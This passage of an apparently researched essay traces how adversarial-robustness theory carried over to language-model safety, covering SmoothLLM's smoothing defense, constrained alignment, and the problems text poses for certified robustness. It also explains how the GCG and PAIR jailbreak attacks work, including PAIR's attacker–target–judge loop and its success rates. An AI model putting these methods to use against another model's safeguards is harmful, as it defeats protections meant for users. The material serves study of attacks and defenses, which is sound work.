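| Tolerance for a share of perturbations | SmoothLLM's success condition | Same mathematics, no stated debt |
| Distribution in place of a maximum | Closed-form policy | Same mathematics, no stated debt |
| Gap between attack loss and goal | PAIR's search with a judge | Same mathematics, no stated debt |
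| Exact cost of robustness in accuracy | SmoothLLM's tests on ordinary tasks | No link found beyond shared wording |
| Lipschitz bounds | None | No link found |

Constrained learning has the best-documented influence. The 2025 alignment paper acknowledges that it draws on Chamon and Ribeiro's theory. Huang and colleagues credit the zero-duality-gap result to a paper on safe reinforcement learning by Santiago Paternain, Miguel Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Ribeiro. In *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning* (2025), Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues, again including Ribeiro and Ding, applied the approach to models that generate samples by removing noise.

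But constrained alignment didn't begin at Penn, whose theory was one of several sources for the field. Huang and colleagues describe their problem as a case of constrained optimization and cite Eitan Altman's book on constrained Markov decision processes, a standard framework for reinforcement learning with limits on average cost. Safe RLHF had already trained a language model with a safety constraint and dual updates, and the 2024 experiments used its original model and both of its score models. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), a separate method, also cites the safe reinforcement learning paper.

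Robey and colleagues acknowledge that SmoothLLM draws on randomized smoothing, which researchers outside Penn developed. J. Zico Kolter, a co-author of the smoothing paper by Cohen and colleagues, served on Robey's thesis committee.

SmoothLLM also resembles probabilistic robustness. A vote over many copies stops a jailbreak that survives less than half of all random perturbations, which is the condition for probabilistic robustness with a tolerance just under 50%. The user chooses the tolerance in the earlier theory, but the majority vote sets the threshold in SmoothLLM.

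The closed-form policy is also related, less obviously, to DALE's distribution over perturbations. Both methods maximize an average over a distribution, but constrained alignment uses a KL penalty, which gives an exponential formula, while DALE limited the squared density, which gave a truncated one. Huang and colleagues derive their formula from a classical one by Donsker and Varadhan, and they cite none of the group's papers on adversarial robustness. Sampling is easier in constrained alignment because the original language model can produce answers directly, while DALE needed an approximate sampler for each image.

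The critique of surrogate losses has a parallel in jailbreak attacks. GCG searches for a string that makes the model begin its response with a phrase such as "Sure, here's how". This is a surrogate for harmful output, since a model can start that way and then say nothing harmful. Patrick Chao, Robey, Dobriban, Hassani, Pappas and Eric Wong developed PAIR, which evaluates the whole response. One language model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the first model revises the prompt. PAIR usually needed fewer than 20 queries and succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 73% to Gemini-Pro and 88% to Vicuna-13B.

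PAIR searches directly for successful attacks, as BETA did when it replaced cross-entropy with the margin by which a wrong class outscores the correct one. But PAIR's problem statement doesn't mention that critique, and PAIR doesn't need a differentiable loss because it doesn't use gradients. A wish to attack models through their public interfaces would explain the design equally well.

Language model work took less from the theorems about clean accuracy. Robey and colleagues report a "trade-off between robustness and nominal performance", a phrase the thesis also uses for image classifiers, but they measure the trade-off on benchmarks and don't derive it. Lipschitz bounds on the network don't appear in the definition of SmoothLLM, in PAIR's problem statement or in the constrained alignment problem. The bound on the curvature of D is a Lipschitz condition, but it limits how fast the slope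 of D changes with ν, not how sensitive the network is to its input.

### What text makes harder

PGD can change a pixel by 2/255, but a character can't be changed by a small amount, so an attacker on text has to choose among separate strings. There are far too many to check. For a 168-character prompt and an alphabet of 100 characters, there are about 10¹⁹ ways to change exactly five characters. Random sampling still works on text, which helps explain why the group carried over smoothing rather than gradient-based certificates. Constrained alignment avoids the difficulty because the probabilities of answers vary continuously, even though the answers are discrete.

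Computation was another obstacle. Robey and colleagues dismissed adversarial training for language models because retraining would take too much of it, and because companies offer some models only through an interface. Huang and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model with open weights in 15-hour runs, which shows that retraining such a model can be practical, but they used ordinary prompts and did not search for attacks.

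Jailbreaks also lack an agreed perturbation set. An adversarial image has to stay close to an original so that its correct label doesn't change. In the general problem that Robey and colleagues define, the attacker may use any prompt that produces an objectionable response, and there is no original to stay close to. Their certificate is based on the number of changed characters, which is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing one letter turns "now" into "not", while a paraphrase can replace almost every character and keep the same meaning.

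For images, the group had found one way to define perturbations without a norm ball. A chapter of Robey's thesis defines the perturbation set as everything a generative model can produce when its internal code stays within a radius δ, and a verifier then tries to prove that the classifier labels the whole set correctly. For sheared images of digits, the verifier succeeded on 76 of 100 images at δ = 0.1 and on 4 at δ = 0.2, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The method could handle only classifiers smaller than common architectures such as ResNet. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the generative model, so a version for text would need a model that covers the ways an attacker might rephrase a request.

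Lipschitz bounds face both of these problems, and standard self-attention has no finite global constant to bound.

Finally, jailbreaks don't come with fixed labels as test images do, so someone has to decide whether a response counts as one. Robey and colleagues say this decision is often subjective, and they assume a function that makes it. Some judges look for keywords, others evaluate the request and the response together, and one evaluates the response without the attacker's prompt. The PAIR chapter of Robey's thesis compares six judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and responses.

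An attack's success rate therefore depends on the judge as well as the model. SmoothLLM's certificate also depends on the judge, because it guarantees only that the judge would classify the response as harmless. Using more copies reduces the effect of random noise, but it doesn't correct for a judge that consistently misses one kind of harmful answer.
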